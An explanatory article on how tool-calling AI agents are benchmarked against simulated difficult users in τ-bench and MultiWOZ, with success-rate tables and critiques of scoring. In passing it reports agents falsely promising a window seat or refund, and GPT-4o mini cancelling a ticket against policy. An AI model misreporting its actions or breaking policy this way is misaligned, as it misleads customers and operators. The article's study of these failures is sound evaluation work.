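# How tool-calling AI agents cope with impossible requests, off-task talk and impatient users

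## Tool-calling agents, difficult users and the benchmarks that test them

A tool-calling agent is a language model that talks with a person and carries out tasks for them by calling software functions, known as tools or APIs. Such agents rebook flights, exchange shoes and dispute card payments, and businesses increasingly use them in customer support and travel. Researchers mostly test them in simulation, where a second language model plays the customer and follows a written goal. In most tests the simulated customer is polite, stays on the subject and asks only for what the agent can do.

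Some paying customers ask an agent for a service it can't provide, some want to chat, and some start shouting when a booking fails. Much of the evidence on how agents cope with them comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method) whose designers had cooperative users in mind. The scoring method also determines which failures a benchmark can reveal, so readers need to understand it before they see any results.

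### One booking, step by step

A traveller might ask an agent for two train tickets from London to Cambridge on Saturday morning and a table for two at an Italian restaurant in the city centre at seven that evening. Before her first message arrives, the agent's context, which is the text that the model takes as input, already contains a page of instructions and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and its parameters, which are the details that the tool accepts. The tool for booking trains accepts only a train number and the number of passengers.

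When the message comes in, the model first writes a few lines of reasoning, which note that it has the day and destination and should search for trains next. Then it writes a function call, a short piece of structured text with the search tool's name and values for its parameters. A program outside the model runs the call against a database of trains and adds the result to the context. The model reads the result, reasons again, and either makes another call or replies to the traveller, perhaps offering to book the 9.15. When she says yes, the model calls the booking tool and gives her the reference number it returns. It then repeats these steps for the restaurant.

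Engineers call this alternation of reasoning and acting ReAct. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) ran their test agents this way in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* and counted a task as failed if the agent did not solve it within 30 steps.

The model produces only text throughout the loop. A booking is made when the outside program executes a booking call, but the model can write "your train is booked" whether or not it has issued that call.

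### The same booking with a difficult user

Shim and colleagues at Seoul National University sorted difficult user behaviour into four categories. They drew the categories from marketing research on customers and from collections of real conversations with chatbots. They also built a scripted simulator that reproduces these behaviours.

Suppose the traveller agrees to the 9.15 and also asks for a window seat. This is an unavailable service request, meaning one that no available tool or tool parameter can fulfil. In this case, the booking tool has no parameter for seat choice. A request for a hired bicycle at the station would also be unavailable, because the agent has no tool for hiring one. A competent clerk would tell her that the system offers no choice of seats and would book the train anyway. An agent might instead call the booking tool with an invented seat parameter and get an error,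 fail to book the train at all, or book it and falsely tell her that she has a window seat.

While choosing a restaurant, a user mentions that she has never been to Cambridge and asks whether to see King's College Chapel first or go punting. The model can answer without a tool, but the same message also contains the restaurant's name, which the agent must use in its next call. Shim and colleagues call this tangential behaviour, or off-task talk in plainer terms. Their definition covers factual questions, questions about the agent's opinion, opinions that the user volunteers and statements of fact. In their simulation, the user also complains when the agent ignores such remarks, because talkative customers may become upset when they aren't given room to talk.

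Then the restaurant is full at seven. The agent reports the failure, and the traveller replies, in an example from Shim and colleagues, "Stop wasting my time and just get it done!" An impatient user, in this sense, reacts to delay or failure with urging, threats or abuse. Her message gives the agent nothing it can use, since the restaurant is still full and she has not said whether eight o'clock would do. The right response is still to offer another time or another restaurant.

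The remaining category is incomplete messages, where the user writes something extremely brief ("Book train, 2") or sends a message before finishing it ("I want to res").

Whichever of these things she does, the database should end up the same, with two places on the 9.15 and a table at an hour she accepts. Researchers can therefore use one answer key to score the agent with both a polite traveller and a difficult one, and compare the results.

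### MultiWOZ, τ-bench and the Berkeley leaderboard

The Cambridge setting comes from MultiWOZ, a 2018 collection of written dialogues in which one person played a tourist and another played the clerk who arranged restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. These recorded dialogues cannot test an agent directly, because the tourist's next line no longer fits once the agent asks something the clerk did not. Shim and colleagues therefore turned the collection into a live test by adding working tools and a database and having a simulated user play the tourist. They kept 89 scenarios that require bookings in more than one domain. They left out tasks in which the tourist only wants information, because a lookup does not change the database and the test's score depends on the database alone.

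τ-bench was a live test from the start. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024 with 50 tasks for an airline and 115 for a retailer. In one airline task the simulated user plays a customer named Mia Li, who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent cannot make the change, she wants it to cancel and rebook. Her instructions also tell her to be concise. The agent has a written policy, under which nobody may modify a basic economy ticket or cancel one more than 24 hours after booking it. A lookup shows that her ticket is basic economy and 21 hours old. Under those two rules the agent has to refuse the change, but it may cancel the ticket and book a new one.

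Her request is forbidden, but the airline agent has a tool that changes flights, and a careless agent could use it. The Cambridge agent has no tool for reserving a window seat, so that request is unavailable whatever its policy says. Forbidden requests are fairly common in τ-bench. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had two language models count how many policy rules the agent would break if it simply complied with each of the 50 airline tasks in a recent version. The averages were 0.38 and 0.60 rules per task. Researchers who study requests that fail because the agent lacks a tool have mostly had to add them to the benchmark themselves.

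The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard ranks models by how accurately they turn a request into a function call with the right name and arguments. It includes multi-turn conversations, but *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that their content is prepared in advance, so they don't cover user goals that are vague or change during the conversation.

τ-bench also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is thus the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

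Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. For example, two agents might try two tasks four times each. Agent A succeeds four times at the train task and twice at the restaurant task, while agent B succeeds three times at each. Both have an ordinary success rate, or pass^1, of 75 percent. For pass^2, agent A scores 1 on the train task and 1/6 on the restaurant task, an average of 58 percent, while agent B scores 1/2 on both, an average of 50 percent. At pass^4, agent A averages 50 percent and agent B zero. A company choosing between them might well prefer A, because it could use A for the train task and not for the restaurant task.

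### What the score leaves out

τ-bench judges a conversation by the state of the database afterwards. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* (2026), a public results page from a company that relays requests to models from many providers, sets out the procedure for the current airline test. A program replays the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the outcome with the database that the agent left behind. It then searches the agent's messages for any strings that the task requires, such as a refund total. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the score is the product:

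reward = (database matches) × (required strings present)

A run that reaches the limit of 200 steps scores 0 whatever the database looks like.

In the window-seat example, the agent books the 9.15 correctly but assures the traveller that she has a window seat, and she finds out on the train that she doesn't. The agent still passes the test because the booking record has no field for seats, so the database is exactly as it should be.

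OpenRouter illustrates the problem with an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that the policy does not let the agent cancel. In one run, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. The run failed because the database had changed. In another run, the same model cited the 24-hour rule and refused, and it passed. The program checked only that the database was unchanged. OpenRouter notes that an agent that refused every request would also have passed. So would an agent that promised the $208 but called no tool. The task includes a note that the agent should refuse, but no person or model compares the transcript with it.

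The search for required strings closes only a small part of this gap. It can catch an agent that leaves out a figure or gets it wrong. In one task, GPT-4o mini downgraded five reservations correctly but told the customer that she had saved $14,965 instead of $23,553, and it scored 0. The search can also be too strict. An agent that writes "$23,552.50" fails if the program looks for "23553". The search does not check for statements the agent should not have made. Shim and colleagues use only the database comparison.

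The same property affects a finding by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon, who compared successful and failed τ-bench runs and separated calls that change the database from calls that only read it. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 percent, and each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19 percent. They conclude that safeguards should concentrate on the calls that change something. This is sensible advice for protecting the database, but a score computed largely from the final database would produce much of this pattern by itself. Such a score also doesn't measure harm that an agent does through what it tells the customer.

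A success rate therefore captures only some of the ways an agent can mishandle difficult users. An impossible request lowers it only if the request disrupts the rest of the agent's work, for example by using up its steps or leading it to make a wrong booking. A false promise doesn't lower it, and neither does a curt answer to a chatty customer or a grovelling one to an angry customer. This is one reason why the score can differ from a human customer's judgement of the same conversation.

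The simulated user is another source of error. OpenRouter has seen it end a conversation before the agent had finished, reveal its hidden instructions, and keep a stuck agent looping until the step limit. Scores also change with the model that plays the customer. OpenRouter uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, and Shim and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, so their scores are not directly comparable.

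### Faults in the tasks

Several groups have checked τ-bench's tasks one by one and found many errors in the airline set. Cuadron and colleagues found that errors limited the best attainable score to about 70 percent on the airline tasks and about 92 percent on the retail tasks. Some answer keys broke the benchmark's policy. One retail key required the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. One airline key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate over a delay. The policy allows this only when the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed the task.

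Vague instructions were even more common. In the same audit, 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. A simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two and the answer key accepted only one. Other answer keys accepted only one outcome where the policy permitted several, such as a booking with no checked bags when three free bags were equally valid.

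Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions, with these average success rates over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

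GPT-5 moved from last to first of the three agents on the airline tasks with no change to the model, so choosing an agent by the original airline scores would have meant choosing the wrong one.

Researchers at Princeton reached a similar conclusion. Their leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known flaws, such as dates in the past that make the requested action impossible. The best score on all 50 tasks is 58.8 percent. On the 26 tasks left after the researchers removed the flawed ones, the best score is 83.1 percent, as reported in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In December 2025 the same group withdrew one agent's results from its older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the worked examples supplied with the agent contained tasks from the test.

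Flawed benchmark tasks do limited damage to comparisons between polite and difficult users if the comparison is a ratio of success rates. A task that no correct agent can pass fails with both kinds of user, so it lowers both success rates and narrows the gap in percentage points, but leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. Vague tasks do more harm because success on them depends partly on luck, which obscures small differences.

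Sierra has since repaired many of the tasks. The third version of the benchmark, announced in March 2026 in *τ³-Bench*, includes corrections from the Amazon audit and from outside contributors, several of them from Anthropic. Even so, the airline tasks scored low when Koren and colleagues at IBM asked two language models to judge whether the expected behaviour fitted the task description and the policy. The averages were between 3.5 and 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Koren and colleagues attribute this partly to the descriptions of expected behaviour, which usually give only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should grant a cancellation. Most retail tasks had no such description at all. Even a judge who read the transcripts would therefore find little in the benchmark about what the agent should have told the customer.

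### Scores in late 2026

When τ-bench appeared in June 2024, the best agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of its tasks, and their pass^8 in retail was below 25 percent. People still cite these figures, but they come from models more than two years old.

τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and added a telecom domain in which the customer also has to act, for instance by changing settings on a phone. τ³-bench added a banking domain and a voice version. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, by May 2026 leading models routinely passed 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks at the first attempt. In late November 2026, the top score on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, was 99.1 percent, which leaves little room to measure further progress on telecom.

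The airline tasks remain harder. GPT-5.1, by then a year old, led OpenRouter's table on 20 November 2026 with 80.0 percent. The table's data feed labels the tasks as "verified", so they are presumably the corrected ones, to which the 70 percent ceiling would not apply. The order at the top means little, because the first 39 entries lie within five points of one another and their standard deviations, where OpenRouter gives them, are mostly between one and four points. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to check whether a model performs worse at one provider than at another.

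Banking is the domain where models still have plenty of room to improve. The agent has to search 698 documents for the rules and procedures that apply, and in some cases for the names of the tools. The best model passed 25.5 percent of these tasks at the first attempt in March 2026 and 37.4 percent in May, when its rate of succeeding in all four of four attempts (pass^4) was 20.6 percent. If it had had the same 37.4 percent chance on every task, pass^4 would have been about 2 percent, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent. In September, the firm had replaced the test in its overall index of model ability with a set of broader office workflows whose tasks are private, as part of a revision meant to make the index harder to game.

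Two of the newer tests touch on difficult customers. In the voice version, the simulated caller interrupts, and the tester can set the caller's patience. Sierra reported in March 2026 that voice agents passed 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, and 26 to 38 percent under realistic conditions. Those conditions combine impatience with background noise, accents and a bad line, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of impatience alone. By May, Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models that answer without reasoning first.

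In the banking tasks, some customers grow frustrated as the conversation goes on. Sierra observed that when this happened, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched the documents again for the right procedure for escalating the case, while weaker models kept to their original plan and stopped searching. Sierra does not say how often it saw this behavior, and the published scores do not separate frustrated customers from calm ones.

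## Experiments with scripted difficult users

Shim and colleagues built a simulator that gives the clearest measurements of how much difficult users hurt an agent's performance, because only the customer's behaviour changes between conditions. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The meaning of these measurements depends on which behaviours they chose and how the simulator reproduces them.

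### Choosing the four behaviours

Shim and colleagues took eight kinds of difficult customer from the marketing literature. These are customers who physically abuse staff, turn verbally aggressive after bad service, commit fraud or other crimes, make illegitimate complaints, ask for services the company doesn't offer, take revenge on the company, want personal rapport with staff, or demand constant attention. They took four more kinds of behaviour from several studies of chatbot users and two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat: messages cut off in the middle, anger at the model, toxic content and requests that lack necessary detail.

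They then dropped everything that needs physical contact or unfolds over more than one conversation, and left out toxic content for ethical reasons. They merged the remaining eight kinds in pairs to make four categories. For instance, they combined illegitimate complaints with requests for unavailable services, and rapport-seekers with customers who demand attention. None of the four categories covers customers who try to deceive the agent.

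This procedure shows that such customers exist, but not how common they are. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sort 1,000 English conversations from WildChat by user behaviour. In 22.6 percent, the user's behaviour departed from the ideal. Lack of detail was the most frequent problem, and impatience and hostility were relatively rare. But their categories include neither off-task talk nor requests for unavailable services, and WildChat's users were talking to a general chatbot, not a company's booking agent. Without frequencies from customer service, nobody can combine results for the four behaviours into a forecast for a real company.

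### How the simulator works

The simulator starts from a cooperative customer played by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model receives a written goal, a few rules and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. It should reveal details only as they become relevant and invent nothing, according to the rules.

Without checks, a simulated customer may omit a price range or leave too early, and the agent would then fail through no fault of its own. Shim and colleagues therefore split each goal into pieces of information, such as the day of the train or the area of the restaurant. After every customer message, a tracker (another call to a language model) marks the pieces that the message contained. If the customer tries to end the conversation while pieces are missing, the program adds them to the message. An ending verifier also stops the customer from leaving too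 early, such as after writing "yes, please go ahead" but before the agent can make the booking.

Each difficult behaviour modifies this cooperative customer. For unavailable service requests, GPT-4.1-mini reads the agent's tools and the customer's goal, then writes three further wishes that suit the goal but that no tool can fulfil, such as a hotel room with a garden view, a guesthouse that takes pets or a special meal on a flight. The program adds these wishes to the goal and tells the customer to include them if the agent can fulfil them, so a customer who follows the instructions should accept a refusal. Some customers persist anyway, such as one in a published conversation who wants a table for seven at a Cambridge hotel restaurant and keeps asking for a private dining room and a Beef Wellington ordered in advance.

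For off-task talk, the program draws a character description at random from Persona Hub, a large collection of invented personas. GPT-4o-mini writes a remark or question that suits the character, and a further call merges it with the customer's planned message about the booking. GPT-4.1-mini then checks whether the agent responded to the remark, counting an apology as a response. If the agent ignored it, the customer complains in at least 15 words. The complaint either joins the next message about the booking or replaces it.

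This check makes mistakes. In one case, a customer looking for a hotel also asks about the highest recorded score in golf. The agent finds the hotel and says it has no access to golf records, but the customer still complains that the question "went completely unanswered".

An impatient user has an outburst only after one of two triggers. The first is a message in which the agent admits that it can't do something. The second is delay, which the simulator counts whenever the user has supplied all the information and the agent still hasn't finished. Each trigger makes an outburst more likely, though the paper does not give the probabilities. The simulator chooses at random between abuse, a threat and urging, and after the outburst it rewrites the user's ordinary messages in a dry, sarcastic tone.

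The model that writes the outbursts has instructions to ignore the context. In one conversation, the agent fails to find a cheap Welsh restaurant, then finds three cheap Chinese ones and asks which to book. The customer sends five angry messages, one of them threatening legal action, before choosing a restaurant. Some real customers would do this, but it is an extreme case of impatience because the customer is now causing the delay.

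To create incomplete messages, the program either rewrites the customer's message in the clipped style of five random examples from the chatbot logs or cuts it off at a random point. The tracker marks any lost information as unsent, so the customer supplies it later.

The users' anger and complaints depend on what the agent does, so weaker agents face more difficult users. An agent that finishes quickly gives an impatient user little to be angry about, and one that answers small talk hears few complaints. This is realistic, but it means that a large drop may reflect both a more difficult user and a less resilient agent.

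After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the customer stated everything the agent needed, which is called the goal alignment check. If not, the program discards the run and repeats it until the check passes. Of 1,230 conversations with cooperative users and the four single behaviours, 37 (3.0 percent) failed. In 18 of these, the customer had stated everything, but GPT-4o-mini had missed, for example, that "Wi-Fi" meant "internet". One graduate student also judged 40 conversations, and the correlation with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Discarding 3 percent of runs can't explain the large differences between conditions, though it might affect the small ones.

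### Success rates for five models

The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Each handled 89 MultiWOZ scenarios and 157 τ-bench scenarios four times per condition, for 356 and 628 runs respectively. Shim and colleagues removed the option to hand over to a human because agents overused it, so the τ-bench total excludes eight tasks for which a hand-over is the correct outcome.

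In τ-bench, the agent has the documentation of every tool in its context from the start, whereas in MultiWOZ it has to look the documentation up with helper tools. This difference matters for the results because each lookup counts towards the limit of 30 steps. However, the MultiWOZ instructions do prepare the agent for impossible requests by telling it to suggest an alternative or persuade the customer to give up.

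These are the success rates in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Off-task talk | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235b, MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-30b, MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
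| Llama-3.1-70b, MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, τ-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b, τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b, τ-bench | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70b, τ-bench | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

The relative success rate allows comparison between models whose success rates with a cooperative user are very different. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235b succeeds in 77.8 percent of runs with a cooperative user and 57.3 percent with off-task talk. Its relative success rate is 57.3 / 77.8, or about 74 percent, so off-task talk reduces its successes by about a quarter.

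Shim and colleagues report that off-task talk reduces successes by 29 percent, averaged over the five models and two benchmarks. The same calculation from their table gives reductions of 18 percent for incomplete messages, 12 percent for unavailable service requests and 11 percent for impatience. It seems surprising that off-task talk reduces successes more than twice as much as impatient users' threats and abuse.

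These averages give every model equal weight, including GPT-4.1-nano, which completes only 12 percent of the τ-bench tasks even for a polite customer. A drop of two percentage points therefore removes a sixth of its successes. Without this model, the averages are 24 percent for off-task talk, 13 for incomplete messages, 10 for unavailable requests and 11 for impatience. Off-task talk still causes the largest average loss, but whether unavailable requests or impatience causes the larger loss depends on which models are in the sample.

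The averages also do not represent the best agent, GPT-4.1-mini. Off-task talk reduced its successes by 4 percent on MultiWOZ and 13 percent on τ-bench. The paper's abstract describes significant degradation in state-of-the-art agents, whereas Shim and colleagues call GPT-4.1-mini relatively robust in their conference slides, which seems closer to the data.

### Sampling error

Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be luck. If an agent succeeds in a share p₁ of n runs in one condition and p₂ of n runs in another, the standard error of the difference is roughly

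√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ, p₁ is 0.927 with cooperative users, p₂ is 0.907 with impatient users, and n is 356. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin is about four points either way, and the observed drop of two points is well inside it. GPT-4.1-nano's apparent improvement with impatient users, from 23.6 to 26.7 percent, is also within its margin, which is more than six points. By contrast, Qwen3-235b's loss of 20.5 points to off-task talk is six times its standard error. These margins are only a rough guide because the formula treats the runs as independent, which they aren't quite, since each scenario appears four times in each condition.

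By this measure, off-task talk lowers success by more than the margin in nine of the ten comparisons, all except GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ. The τ-bench results for impatience and unavailable requests are much weaker. Success falls in all ten comparisons, but never by more than the margin. Averaged over the five models, each behaviour lowers success by about three points, with a margin of about two, so there is probably a modest effect.

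A drop within the margin may still be real. In the appendix, Shim and colleagues combine the original 89 scenarios with 143 simpler MultiWOZ scenarios that need a booking in only one domain. On this larger set, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 94.0 percent with cooperative users to 89.2 percent with impatient ones, although Shim and colleagues write that it maintained its performance when users were impatient. If the extra scenarios also ran four times each, the margin is about 2.5 points, so this loss is probably real. GPT-4.1-nano had improved with impatient users on the original scenarios, but it lost two points on the larger set.

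### Raising the step limit

Difficult users make conversations longer, so a critic could object that the agents would have finished the job with more than 30 steps. Shim and colleagues tested this by raising the limit to 50 steps for the two weakest agents on MultiWOZ, with these success rates:

| Model and step limit | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Off-task talk | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
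|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30b, 30 steps | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-30b, 50 steps | 47.8 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 30 steps | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 50 steps | 22.5 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 19.4 | 16.6 |

The gap between cooperative and difficult users persists, but it shrinks for off-task talk, whereas the paper concludes that it stays at a comparable level. With off-task talk, Qwen3-30b's relative success rate rises from 56 to 72 percent and GPT-4.1-nano's from 42 to 56 percent. Qwen3-30b's rate rises about as much with incomplete messages. For these two agents, the step limit seems to account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the loss in success from off-task talk, though the large sampling error makes these fractions approximate.

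A real customer service has no limit of exactly 30 steps, but failures caused by the limit still reflect a practical problem, because customers give up on agents that take too long and the operator pays for every step. They are a different kind of failure from booking the wrong train, and a developer would fix them differently.

Time pressure explains little of the larger Qwen model's decline with off-task talk. On MultiWOZ, 5 percent of Qwen3-235b's runs ended in failure at the limit with cooperative users and 9 percent with off-task talk, an increase of four points compared with a total loss of 20.5. Most of the additional failures came in conversations that ended before the limit, when the agent still had time to complete the bookings.

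### Chatter or complaints?

In the off-task condition, the customer digresses and complains when the agent ignores the digressions. Instead of confirming the hotel dates, the customer may complain that the agent ignored a remark about golf. The agent then uses a step to apologize, and the customer makes another remark that the agent may also ignore.

GPT-4.1-nano received the most complaints of the five models, and the share of its MultiWOZ runs that failed at the step limit rose from 15 percent with cooperative users to 44 percent with off-task talk. The complaints may have hurt its performance as much as the digressions did. Shim and colleagues did not test off-task talk without complaints on MultiWOZ or τ-bench, so their figure of 29 percent measures the combined effect of digressions and complaints about being ignored. Off-task talk from users who don't mind being ignored would presumably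 do less harm.

The design also rewards agents for chatting. A company might prefer its booking agent to decline politely and return to the booking, as one agent did when told about Cambridge's famous alumni. That customer kept complaining about other remarks the agent left unanswered. The complaints are based on marketing studies and call-centre advice, where the talkative customer is speaking to a person, and people may not react the same way to software.

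### Two behaviours at once

Real customers can be talkative, angry and terse in the same conversation. Shim and colleagues tested all six pairs of behaviours, using only GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. On MultiWOZ, they compared their simulator with a simpler one that has no extra modules and merely describes the behaviours in the customer's instructions, which is how τ-bench's own simulated users work. The success rates were:

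| Pair of behaviours | MultiWOZ | MultiWOZ, instructions only | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cooperative) | 92.7 | 93.5 | 45.5 |
| Impatience and unavailable requests | 82.3 | 84.6 | 40.9 |
| Off-task talk and incomplete messages | 76.1 | 87.6 | 34.6 |
| Off-task talk and unavailable requests | 86.0 | 84.6 | 36.8 |
| Impatience and off-task talk | 82.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| Incomplete messages and unavailable requests | 78.1 | 90.4 | 40.0 |
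| Incomplete messages and impatience | 80.1 | 92.4 | 38.1 |

The most robust of the five agents loses an average of 12 points on MultiWOZ and 8 on τ-bench when its customer is difficult in two ways. Some pairs of behaviours lower the success rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. On MultiWOZ, off-task talk alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by 3.4 points and incomplete messages alone lowered it by 4.5. Added together, these drops would leave a success rate of about 85 percent, but the pair brought it down to 76. The effects of the other pairs are closer to additive, and on τ-bench there is no consistent pattern.

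Scores were lowest on MultiWOZ when users combined off-task talk with incomplete messages, and lowest on τ-bench when they combined it with impatience. Shim and colleagues consider these the two least natural pairs. People who type in fragments seldom offer opinions about food, and people in a hurry seldom prolong the conversation. The more plausible pairs, such as impatience with unavailable requests, lowered GPT-4.1-mini's scores by about 5 to 15 points.

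With the instructions-only simulator, the average loss on MultiWOZ is 5 points instead of 12. Behaviour with the same name can therefore be mild or severe depending on how the simulator produces it. A lower score also doesn't show that a simulator is better, because an unrealistically nasty customer would lower scores too.

### Are the simulated customers realistic?

Shim and colleagues had nine annotators compare pairs of conversations from the two simulators for 30 scenarios and pick the one in which the difficult behaviour seemed more realistic. Three annotators judged each pair. The annotators preferred the full simulator about 70 percent of the time overall, with 83 percent for impatience, 70 percent for unavailable requests and 67 percent for off-task talk.

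These preferences show that the extra modules improve on a bare instruction. They are weak evidence of how close either simulator comes to real customers, because the annotators never saw a conversation with one. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on airline and retail tasks. In that comparison, the simulated customers with off-task talk, impatience and unavailable requests were less human-like than the benchmark's ordinary polite customer.

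### Programming and question answering

To see whether the pattern holds outside customer service, Shim and colleagues adapted the simulator to two further benchmarks and ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30b on them. In ColBench, a customer wants a Python function, and the agent, which has no tools, must ask questions to find out what the function should do. The pattern resembles the one for bookings. Off-task talk reduces successes by an average of 15 percent, incomplete messages by 13 percent and impatience by 9 percent (calculated from their results). Unavailable requests do no harm on average, and Qwen3-30b does better with them (36.2 percent against 29.4 without).

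In MINT, the agent solves mathematics, programming and factual problems with a Python interpreter or a Wikipedia search, and the simulated user comments on its attempts instead of asking for a service. Impossible requests therefore take the form of advice that the agent can't follow with its tools. Averaged over the four sets of problems, this advice was the most harmful behaviour, reducing successes by 8 percent, while off-task talk reduced them by 6 percent. The worst case was GPT-4.1-nano on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, where impossible advice reduced its success rate from 54.6 to 38.3 percent. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate barely changed on any of the four sets.

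Shim and colleagues removed the complaints about ignored remarks from MINT because the agent there doesn't reply to the user. Off-task talk without complaints lowers performance by 6 percent in MINT, compared with 29 percent for off-task talk with complaints in the booking tests. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much the complaints matter, but it fits the suspicion that they cause a good part of the drop.

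### Newer models

The five agents run on models from 2024 and 2025, and nothing in the original experiment tells us whether later models behave the same way. Xie and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the software company Cresta, reran the four scripts in October 2026 with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agents. They used airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ³-bench and food-delivery tasks from another benchmark, VitaBench. For three of the behaviours, the success rates changed by these percentage points from the ordinary simulated user:

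| Domain and agent | Unavailable requests | Off-task talk | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | −14.2 | −6.2 |
| Telecom, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +3.7 | −10.2 | +0.6 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 | −5.3 | −2.0 | −9.0 |
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +10.0 | +6.7 | 0.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4 | +4.3 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Delivery, GPT-5.4 | −9.2 | −5.8 | −9.2 |
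| Delivery, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.8 | −3.3 | +3.3 |

The newer models do not show the consistent decline seen in the 2025 experiment. Unavailable requests make no difference on average, and off-task talk and impatience each lower the success rate by about three points. Impatience lowered the older models' success rates on τ-bench by close to the same amount, but the newer models start from much higher rates. GPT-5.4 completes 87 percent of the airline tasks with the ordinary user, so three points are a small part of its successes.

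Most of the individual figures are imprecise because each rests on only 40 to 54 tasks, with three runs per task. Xie and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for other simulated users in the same domains. A 25.3-point drop for GPT-5.4 on telecom had an interval of 12 to 39 points, and a 10-point drop on the airline tasks had an interval of −7 to 28. If the margins here are similar, only the effect of off-task talk on telecom is large enough to stand out from chance variation. Telecom customers have to carry out some of the steps themselves, so digressions may do more harm there.

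The rerun also changed the original setup in ways that could hide or create a difference in results. GPT-5.4 played the customer instead of GPT-4.1-mini, and the limit was 100 steps instead of 30, which would help any agent that spends steps on apologies. In 21 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failed telecom runs with impatient users, the simulated customer made an error serious enough to affect the task.

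Newer models still have trouble with other kinds of customer. Xie and colleagues had a language model rewrite the customer's manner over many rounds to find what made a particular agent fail, while other models checked that the task remained solvable. The resulting customers lowered GPT-5.4's success by 6 to 34 points in all 12 domains tried. On τ³-bench, they were civil but mostly gave little information, added requests one by one or handled only one step at a time. One of them, in a retail task, thinks "in tiny service tickets" and mentions a change of address only after the agent has begun on the laptop order. The comparison with the scripted behaviours is uneven, because the search selected these customers for making the agent fail.

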